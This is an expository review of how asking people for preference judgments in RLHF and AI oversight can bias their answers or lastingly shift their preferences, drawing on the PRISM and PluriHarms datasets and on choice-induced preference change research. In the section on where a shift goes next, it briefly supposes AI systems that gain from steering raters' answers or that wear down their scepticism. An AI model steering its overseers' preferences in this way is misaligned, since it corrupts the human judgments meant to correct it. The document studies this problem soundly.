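# Eliciting human feedback for AI oversight without changing the overseer's preferences

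## How human judgments train AI systems, and how asking can change them

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems rely on people to judge which behaviour is good. People compare a system's outputs, rate them or answer questions about what they want, and developers use the replies to train the system and later to check it. Anyone whose judgments are used this way is an *overseer*, whether a paid rater or an ordinary user. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting an overseer to express a preference, and a *query* is one question within it, including its wording, its options and their order.

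The wording of a query can bias an overseer's answer, and answering can give her a preference she would not otherwise have had. Developers usually treat her answers as reports of existing preferences, but a system trained on them also learns any influence the questions had.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) call human judgment critical at every stage of alignment training: when developers curate data, when a system learns from people's preferences, when auditors examine the system and when someone supervises it at work. They write in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), that the cognitive and social side of those judgments remains "strikingly under-examined".

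### From a comparison to a trained system

The best-known way to train AI systems on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects human preferences and trains a *reward model* on them to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model further, rewarding it for outputs that the reward model scores highly.

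Raters repeat a small task. The language model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Some interfaces also let her rate how much better it is on a scale of five or eight points, though developers often reduce this to a plain choice before training. Her choice is relative, so it counts even if both outputs are wrong or both are right. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single score. Once it predicts the raters' choices reasonably well, it replaces them and can score far more outputs than they could read.

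The standard route from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts. In training, the developer knows the raters' choices but not the scores, so the training procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the average of $-\ln P$ over those choices. With scores of 2 and 1, $-\ln P$ is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. A run of votes for B therefore narrows the gap between the scores and eventually puts B's score above A's.

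As Lambert explains, the Bradley–Terry model gives each item an underlying strength and treats people's choices as noisy reflections of it. Applied to an overseer, the model assumes that a stable preference exists before the query arrives. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) find that RLHF as a whole likewise assumes that each person has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions hold to varying degrees. The assumptions are reasonable where raters understand the criterion in the same way, have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. A choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably meets these conditions. The assumptions are much shakier for new questions and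 for questions that depend on values.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, presents the formula more modestly, as a local approximation in which the score stands for whatever aspects of an output the rater was using to judge the sampled examples. On that reading, the score doesn't have to reflect anything that existed before the query. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts just has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. But developers apply a reward model's scores to new prompts, months later, on behalf of people who never saw the query, and that use requires the stronger assumption again.

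### One rater and a family's messages

Suppose a company is building a household assistant that keeps a family's calendar. The assistant makes mistakes because the parents often change plans by text message and nobody updates the calendar. The company asks a rater which of two behaviours is better. In output A, the assistant reads the family's messages to catch these changes. In output B, it doesn't read them and asks the parents to enter changes by hand. The rater has never thought about whether an assistant should read a family's messages, and she picks A.

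At least three different things could have happened.

She may have reported a view she already held. The assistant is new to her, but perhaps she has a settled rule that covers it, such as that phones in her house stay on the kitchen table and anyone may look at them. If so, she applied that rule to the question and would have given the same answer to any fair wording.

Or she may have had no such rule and formed a view only when asked. The query mentioned scheduling mistakes, she remembered a missed swimming lesson, and A looked sensible. Had the query mentioned a teenager's private conversations, she might have picked B. A week later she has forgotten the view she formed, and her opinion is what it would have been if she had never been asked, possibly none at all. Her answer expressed a *constructed preference*, which she put together while answering, using the considerations the query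 brought to mind.

In the third case, she formed the view in the same way but kept it. A month later, a friend mentioned buying such an assistant, and she said with some conviction that it should read the family's messages, since otherwise it would get the calendar wrong.

In all three cases, the company records one vote for A over B, and that vote changes the reward model's scores by the same amount. Nobody can tell from that single vote which case it was. The second case is not unusual, since decades of survey and judgment research have found people forming answers on the spot. As a result, who the raters are can matter a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

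### State, query, answer, later state

A little notation keeps the cases apart. Let $S$ be the overseer's state just before the query, meaning her beliefs, memories, values, mood and anything else that bears on her judgment. Let $Q$ be the query, $Y$ her answer, and $S'$ her state at some later time. Then

$$Y = f(S, Q), \qquad S' = g(S, Q, Y)$$

Chance affects both the rater's answer and her later state, and the later state also depends on everything else that happens to her in the meantime. It depends on the query as well as the answer because reading a question can be enough to change someone. For example, the rater may learn from the question that assistants can read messages.

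Now let $S'_{\varnothing}$ be the state she would have been in at that same later time if nobody had put the query to her, and let $p(\cdot)$ be the preference on the issue that goes with a given state. Her *baseline preference* at that time is $p(S'_{\varnothing})$. A *preference shift* is a lasting difference between what she does prefer and that baseline:

$$\text{shift} = p(S') - p(S'_{\varnothing})$$

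A *response effect* is a change in the answer that comes from how the query is presented and leaves no lasting change in the person. Two versions of the same query, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, produce different answers, $f(S, Q_1) \neq f(S, Q_2)$, but $p(S')$ still equals $p(S'_{\varnothing})$.

The rater who applied her household rule shows neither effect. The one who forgot shows a response effect if the mention of scheduling mistakes tipped her towards A. The one who kept her new view has undergone a preference shift. This could have happened even with perfectly balanced wording, because a neutral question can still make her think about something for the first time and form a view that she keeps. Better wording can therefore address the response effect but may not prevent the preference shift.

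A single query can also produce both effects. Suppose that her baseline support for message-reading, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 40 throughout. A query about missed lessons might raise her answer to 70, and a month later her support might be 45. Of the 30-point rise, 25 points were a response effect and 5 are a preference shift. The split would have been different an hour after the query, so any figure for a preference shift needs to state when it was measured.

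The definition compares the rater's view at a later date with the view she would have held on that date if nobody had asked her. Comparing her views before and after the query would be simpler, but people's views also change for other reasons. Suppose she stood at 40 before the query and stands at 60 four weeks after it. In between, her son missed a dental appointment because of a muddled calendar, and that alone would have taken her to 55. The before-and-after comparison shows a change of 20 points, of which the query caused 5. This comparison can also miss an effect. If she is still at 40 after four weeks, but only because her earlier answer kept her from moving to 55, the comparison shows no change even though the query shifted her by minus 15 points.

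If she had never considered the issue, there may also be no earlier figure to subtract, and trying to get one would mean querying her. Comparing her preferences after a query with what they would have been without it is difficult too, because nobody can observe the same person both asked and unasked. Researchers have to estimate the missing case from other people.

By this definition, elicitation caused the shift, but the shift isn't necessarily bad. The rater may have learned something true about calendars, or noticed a value she would stand by on reflection.

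### Where a shift goes next

A response effect distorts one answer, or one batch of answers to the same wording, while a preference shift stays with the person and appears first in her next judgments. After answering the question about messages, she may spend the afternoon comparing assistants that read email, track locations or listen for a doorbell. Lambert points out that developers treat such labels as independent, although labelling many examples in sequence can shift preferences. He lists among the field's open questions "How does repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" Even careful studies leave this unmeasured. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on safety-related tasks, an average of about 86 each. Raters saw related items in one of the eight datasets, and the researchers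 did not separately estimate order effects.

Developers collect preference data in repeated rounds. Lambert describes a typical contract as running for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. Developers want comparisons between outputs of the current model, or one closely related to it, because such data trains best. If the rater's new view helps to produce a model that offers to read messages more often, the next round will show her more such offers, and she will judge them with the view she acquired in the first round. This can happen without anyone intending it, though a system that gains from steering people's answers would make it worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly warns that when raters' scepticism has worn down through reliance on fluent, agreeable systems, preference training on their judgments would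 increasingly reward the conditions that made their oversight ineffective. This warning is a prediction, not an observation of a training run, but the feedback loop it relies on is ordinary practice.

The reward model also learns the shift in raters' preferences. If raters would split evenly over message-reading without earlier queries, the two behaviours deserve equal scores. But if those queries have moved enough raters that 73% now favour message-reading, the fitted difference in scores becomes 1. The training procedure cannot distinguish this from a difference of 1 that existed before the queries, and the developer then applies it to households that took no part. Checking the reward model against new judgments from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because the two would agree well when both contain the shift.

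For some tasks, an outside standard limits the damage. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on *Cognitive Science* treats systematic human error as a problem with judging outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, even if a rater cannot see it immediately. For example, code that crashes will still crash even if a rater comes to like it. The question about the family's messages is different because the right answer depends largely on what the people concerned want. When elicitation changes what they want, it also changes the standard, so there may be no error left to detect.

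Voudouris and colleagues organise their research programme around five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgments are biased and change with the context. People also hold different values and argue over them. They have limited attention and can review only so many outputs. They have trouble reasoning about hypothetical situations, and they cannot reliably check work that goes beyond their expertise. The rater faces all five in her small task. A mention of missed lessons can sway her judgment, and the parents and the teenager may want different things. She has perhaps a minute to spare and dozens of comparisons still to do. She has to imagine living with an assistant that reads everything, and she cannot check what it would do with what it reads.

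The first bottleneck closely resembles response effects. The list does not include lasting change in the overseer as a separate bottleneck, but such change complicates work on the other four because the obvious remedies involve more elicitation. For example, the institute's agenda includes the question of whether raters give better training signals when they discuss their preferences first or take longer to reflect. Either approach might help, but it might also change the raters' preferences.

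Researchers have begun to object to treating the overseer as fixed. Shi and colleagues criticise standard methods for dividing work between people and models because those methods treat the human as a static oracle, when both assistance and practice change how well people judge. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, criticises current approaches for optimising "against a fixed (if fuzzy) human target", when people's values depend on context and change over time, and dealing with AI systems may be one cause of that change.

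Replacing human raters with AI does not remove the problem. AI now provides much of the feedback that human raters once did. Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes one common arrangement, in which an AI evaluator judges outputs against a "constitution", a set of principles that people have written. Somebody had to ask those people what the principles should be. If the asking shifted their preferences, the evaluator would apply the resulting principles to every comparison it makes.

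## Answers that are formed by the question

The rater who preferred the assistant that reads messages may have had no view until they were asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied such answers since the 1960s, mostly with questions about politics and money. Recent work has looked for the same patterns in the ratings that AI developers use.

### Answering without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions on separate occasions, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Many of them apparently had no view on the issue, and an answer given without one is called a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example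 in AI feedback. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which is hard to explain by any preference about greetings.

As *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) explains, people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. One rater scored a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. The reply looks balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone thinking about candour. If the rater cares about both, her score depends on which comes to mind, but it still carries some information about her values.

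The problem also affects serious questions. Economists often ask people how much they would pay to protect a natural resource. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that this method makes unrealistic mental demands, because people must produce a price they have never had reason to work out.

### Changing the format, the wording or the order

Experiments have repeatedly found that a person's preference between two options changes with how the options are described and how she gives her answer, although a settled preference should survive both changes.

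In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank the same gambles differently depending on how they are asked. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $100. Many people choose the safer bet when comparing the two directly, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a *preference reversal*. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the sums of money when naming a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing. A person can give both answers carefully and might repeat both reliably. An AI developer who asks raters to compare outputs could therefore get a different ranking from one who asks for scores.

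Framing effects come from how the options are described. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most people choose the gamble.

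The order of questions can also change people's answers. Suppose a theatregoer arrives to find that she has lost her ticket, or that she has lost the same amount in cash before buying one, and must decide whether to buy a ticket now. Her finances are the same either way. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, quotes Kahneman's informal observation that people who heard the lost-ticket version first often refused to buy, then agreed to buy in the lost-cash version. Those who heard the cash version first tended to say yes both times. Their answer to the ticket question depended on what they had just answered, and a rater working through dozens of comparisons also answers each one just after another.

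### What the elicitor controls

In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that dates from 1980, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein challenged the belief that careful questioning is a neutral tool for reading off people's values. They listed the ways in which an elicitor, the person asking, can affect the values that people express. The list has four groups, which the household assistant can illustrate:

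- Defining the issue. The elicitor decides whether there is a problem, which options and consequences matter, what to call them and how people should answer. The company made missed appointments the problem and offered two behaviours with nothing in between.
- Controlling the person's perspective. The elicitor can make some considerations more prominent or more important, and can choose when to ask. The week after a missed swimming lesson is a good time to collect votes for reading messages.
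- Changing the person's confidence in her answer. She may mistake a view that the question suggested for one of her own, or think her views more coherent than they are.
- Changing the person. A question can destroy a perspective she had, give her a new one or deepen an existing one.

The first two groups can produce response effects without changing the person for long. The fourth can produce a preference shift. The third could contribute to one, since people seem more likely to keep a view they feel sure of.

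Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also warned that an elicitor can introduce random error, systematic error and unduly extreme judgments. Collecting more answers to the same query averages out only the random error. If every rater reads about missed appointments, adding more raters won't remove the resulting bias.

### Does practice uncover a preference or build one?

The economist Charles Plott offered a more optimistic account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his *discovered preference hypothesis*, each person has coherent preferences that an unfamiliar task can obscure. With enough incentive and experience, she works out what she wants and her choices become stable. Her early answers were inaccurate reports of preferences she already had. On the constructed view, practice may also make her answers steadier, but only because she has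 built a preference and grown used to it.

Steady answers after practice therefore fit both accounts. A better test would give people different starting points. Suppose a company randomly divides new customers into two groups. It describes its assistant to one group as a way to prevent missed appointments and to the other as software that reads a teenager's messages. Both groups then use the same assistant for six months. If practice uncovers preferences that people already had, average support in the two groups should converge. If the groups settle at different levels, the description has helped to form the preference. Convergence would support Plott's account less strongly than a lasting difference would count against it, because six months with the same product could also teach both groups the same new preference.

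The available experiments are less direct. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and three colleagues gave people repeated choices with real incentives, sometimes in markets. People often kept violating expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. This is evidence against a general version of Plott's hypothesis, though some preferences could still be there to discover.

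Kahneman came to hold a position between the two. He thought people sometimes recognise that one of their conflicting answers better expresses what they want, as they seemed to with the lost cash. But when people saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which was right. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" to consult even in the easier cases. Whether people have a preference to find probably varies by question, so a developer can't assume they always do.

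Even if Plott is right, most human feedback on AI comes from the stage at which he expects biases, because raters judge unfamiliar outputs quickly and rarely experience the results of their judgments.

### Looking for unstable answers in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a stable preference. Temporal consistency means that a rater gives the same item a similar score at different times. Framing consistency means that her score survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone, and order consistency that it survives a change in the order of presentation. For each of these, the researcher can calculate how often rater $a$ agrees with herself:

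$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of test items, $r_a(x,c)$ is her score for item $x$ under condition $c$, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, such as 15 points. The bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The fourth test, cross-item consistency, measures the correlation between her scores on different items that involve the same value. Someone who strongly defends privacy in a question about phones but dismisses it in one about email would score low on this test.

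Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a rating means what the developer thinks it means. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

The researchers applied the temporal and framing tests to two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

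Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. That was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). They then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted them by likely cause:

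| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | The noncommittal reply about Kanye West: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9.1%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | A chatbot agreeing with a political opinion: 63 and 85 |

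PluriHarms has the most extreme example of a framing effect. One prompt asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and another asked for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person gave the first prompt a rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

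They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### How much the figures can bear

The two headline rates of inconsistency are probably too high. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Someone who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher was being sensible, but still counted as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure. By the rule in the study's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind.

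The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, though imperfect. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt at different levels of harm and kept at most two, so similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Raters as a group gave the first reactor prompt 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the person who answered 100 and 0 was exaggerating a difference that others also saw. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is more convincing. Its two versions averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Even for this pair, nobody rated the same wording twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the wording and how much was noise.

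Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 repeats because the scores differed, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on a coder's judgments about content, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such an exchange. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which is close to what the method assumed. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

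Some of the repeats may also have been two copies on one screen, not replies seen at different times. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model, which can easily answer "thank you" the same way twice. Kirk and colleagues note that these paired replies were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, which came from different models. In that case, scoring one copy 100 and the other 50 wouldn't show a change of mind over time. The participant may have wanted to mark one copy as her pick, or she may not have moved the second slider. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50.

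I would put even less weight on the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues decided whom to filter out by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of her ratings. They did not use repeated questions for this. But prompts on the same theme range from mild to serious, so a rater who distinguishes between them can look less consistent than one who scores them all near 100. This might also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

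The headline figure is hard to reconstruct. The appendix describes repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine them. Li and colleagues also deliberately favoured borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, so ordinary datasets would probably show fewer flips. A flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering improves a reward model, which they describe as an open question.

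### Could it just be noise or inattention?

Some researchers would handle all this with a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater or an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some, so the two need different treatment. They add that the inconsistency leans towards permissive verdicts and would not average out. The second argument relies on their questionable measure of inconsistency, but the first seems right to me. A model can adjust for wording only if the data include several wordings, and most preference datasets contain one answer to one version of each query.

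Inattention is a simpler explanation, and it surely accounts for some cases. The person who gave 47 to a reply that only echoed the user probably hadn't read it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, and vary with content and wording. PluriHarms had already excluded eight people who failed a check. However, someone who passes three checks can still lapse somewhere among 150 ratings, and people may pay less attention to dull or technical prompts. A researcher could separate the explanations by repeating some items word for word and rewording others. Ratings should vary equally in both sets if lapses are the only cause, and more for the reworded items if wording also matters.

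Despite these problems, the data show that some people give very different scores to the same or nearly the same content, so a developer who treats every score as a report of a settled preference will sometimes be wrong.

They do not show that rating changed anyone's preferences, because they include no comparison with similar people who were never asked. The consistency tests can't replace that comparison, and the temporal test could even mislead. A rater who forms a view while answering and then keeps it will give the same answer next time and pass. Her consistency would suggest that she already had the preference before the query, even though the query created it.

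## How giving an answer changes later preferences

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether choosing something makes people like it more, which is one way that answering a query could cause a preference shift. Most of their experiments use posters, snacks or photographs of faces. For about fifty years, the experiments contained the same statistical mistake. Corrected experiments still suggest a real but smaller effect.

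### Rate, choose, rate again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked female students to rate household appliances by how much they would like to own them. Each student chose between two of the appliances and later rated them again. On average, the chosen appliance's rating rose and the rejected one's fell. Researchers call the rise plus the fall the *spread*. If a student first gives a toaster and a radio 5 points each, picks the toaster, and then gives the toaster 5.4 and the radio 4.7, the spread is 0.7 points. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports that researchers later used this method with foods, jobs and music albums, and usually found the same pattern.

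There are two classic explanations. According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the student feels uncomfortable because the radio she rejected had good points and the toaster she chose has bad ones. She eases the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory* proposes that people often work out what they like by looking at what they have done, much as they would work out what a stranger likes, so the change requires no discomfort. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it, forgetting that she was in a rush that day or that the shampoo was on promotion.

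The rater who voted for the message-reading assistant could go through either process. She might play down the teenager's privacy to feel better about her vote, or she might remember the vote and conclude that she doesn't mind assistants reading messages.

Some of the change may happen earlier, while people are still deciding. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had 178 people rate snacks one at a time, choose between them in pairs, and rate them again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks in each pair on sliders before submitting a choice. The slider ratings were further apart than the initial ratings, and the final ratings moved partway back. In one of these groups, the slider ratings also served as the choice, so people had a reason to exaggerate the gap. Even so, the result suggests that comparing two options can change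 how someone values them before they have a decision to defend.

Dissonance theory has also lost some of the support it had from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that writers who had a free choice about the essay will change their attitude more than writers who had little choice (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024, *When replication fails*). *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports a joint test of this prediction by many laboratories and concludes that it is doubtful whether such experiments give robust evidence for dissonance. Free-choice experiments use a different procedure and need to be judged separately.

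### A spread without any change of preference

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that Brehm's method can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Their argument assumes only that people's ratings and choices both roughly follow their preferences, and that the ratings contain some error.

Suppose a woman first rates two posters 5 each, although her true values are 5.5 for poster A and 4.5 for poster B. When she has to choose between them, she picks A 80% of the time. Choosing doesn't change her preferences, so her second ratings average 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B whichever poster she picked.

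If she picks A, the chosen poster rises by half a point on average and the rejected one falls by half a point, which makes a spread of 1. If she picks B, the chosen poster falls and the rejected one rises, which makes a spread of −1. The expected spread is therefore

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

A researcher would attribute these 0.6 points to the act of choosing, although the woman's preferences never changed. More generally, if two items with equal first ratings have true values that differ by $g$, and she picks the one she values more with probability $p$, the expected spread is $(2p-1)g$. This artefact vanishes if the true values are equal or if she picks at random. Otherwise, her choice is evidence of which poster she already preferred, and the researcher uses that same choice to predict which poster's rating will rise.

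Some researchers had used a second choice in place of a second rating, but the same problem arises. Suppose a child likes three stickers about equally, picks A over B, and then chooses between B and C. Her first choice is compatible with only three orders of preference, ABC, ACB and CAB, and C ranks above B in two of them. She should therefore pick B only about a third of the time even if her preferences haven't changed. In one such experiment four-year-olds picked B 37% of the time, and because this was less than half, the researchers had taken it as evidence that preferences had changed.

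Chen and Risen removed the artefact with a control group that rated the items twice before choosing. A choice can't affect earlier ratings, but it still reveals which item the person preferred. In the poster example, this rate–rate–choose group would also have an expected spread of 0.6. If a group that chose between its two ratings had a spread of 0.9, choosing would account for the other 0.3.

Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The spread, which is how far the chosen print rose plus how far the rejected one fell, was 2.20 places when the choice came before the second ranking and 1.75 when it came after, a difference that could easily be chance. The students made twelve choices and expected to keep only one of the prints they picked, so perhaps they had little to justify. In a second experiment, 100 students each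 expected to receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came before the second ranking and 0.94 when it came after, a borderline difference (p = 0.06).

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the general theorem behind Chen and Risen's objection is false. They built a model that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions but can produce a zero or negative spread. The theorem does hold when both options start with equal ratings, as the posters did. Decades of positive spreads are therefore still some evidence that choosing changes preferences, but their size is unreliable.

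### What remains after the correction

Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected results and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (d = 0.26), against 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) gives the best current estimate. It combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all with designs that avoid the artefact, and found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias explained the result. Choosing does seem to change preferences, by about two-thirds as much as the uncorrected studies suggested.

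A large preregistered experiment published the same year found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had people choose between lotteries for real money. In the first eight choices, they paired each target lottery with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so participants who wanted more money would reject the target in the first case and choose it in the second. Participants then chose between the same targets and new lotteries that were neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people analyzed, those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The sample size gave the experiment a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of Enisman and colleagues' average.

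This is strong evidence that merely picking something doesn't make people want it more, but weaker evidence about difficult choices. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over the same chance of £4.50 has no doubts to settle and learns nothing about her tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic distinguish the effect they tested from the effect of choices that involve a trade-off.

But people don't always discount an uninformative choice. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports an experiment in which 22 people made blind choices between faces they had rated equally. They later rated the chosen faces higher than before, even though they knew by then that the choices had been random. Neither a need to justify their choices nor a sensible inference from those choices about what they liked explains this very well.

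Repeated choosing may also bias later choices without changing what people say they like. In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) ran nine tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from another 350. Repeating an option more often in one context was associated with more biased choices. Yet in *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, 48 people rated items they had chosen often no higher than items they had chosen rarely. A rater who judges outputs for hours could develop a habit of picking a certain kind of answer without changing her stated opinion of it.

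It is unclear how long these changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two early studies with different results. The spread held steady for 30 minutes in one and had disappeared after 90 minutes in the other. A later experiment with holiday destinations is sometimes cited as evidence that preferences were still changed three years later. Izuma and Murayama object that people in its control condition made their choices three years after the first session, when those choices might have been more or less noisy. They also object that the researchers reported no significant difference between the conditions after three years. Most of the evidence is about changes within a single session. Those changes are enough to affect a rater's next comparison, but we can infer little from them about her views a month later.

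### Liking what you think you chose

Another way to avoid the artefact is to mislead people about what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

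The follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), had 40 people choose between faces in 15 pairs, with three swaps per person, and then choose from all the pairs again without swaps. The experimenters picked the swapped trials at random, so people's existing preferences can't explain a difference between swapped and normal trials.

| First round | Chose the same face again |
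|---|---|
| Normal trials | 93.3% |
| All swapped trials | 56.6% |
| Swapped trials that people noticed | 82.5% |
| Swapped trials that people did not notice | 43.8% |

When people missed the swap, more than half of their later choices were for the face they had originally rejected. The fairest comparison is still between 93.3% and 56.6%, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference, and they would then be less consistent anyway. When participants later rated the faces one at a time, they rated their original choices 1.2 points higher than the rejected faces on normal trials, and 0.2 points higher on swapped trials. Most of that difference came from higher ratings for the rejected faces on swapped trials.

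A swap also makes people look at the rejected face for longer, and familiarity alone can increase liking. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with two groups of 20. One group had the usual swaps. The other looked at either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing which it was. People repeated their choice in 61.6% of the swapped trials and 78.3% of the trials in which they had knowingly looked at the rejected face, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant. Familiarity may still have contributed. Consistency fell by 22 points in the group with swaps and by 10 in the other, and the study was too small to rule out that the 10-point fall was a real effect.

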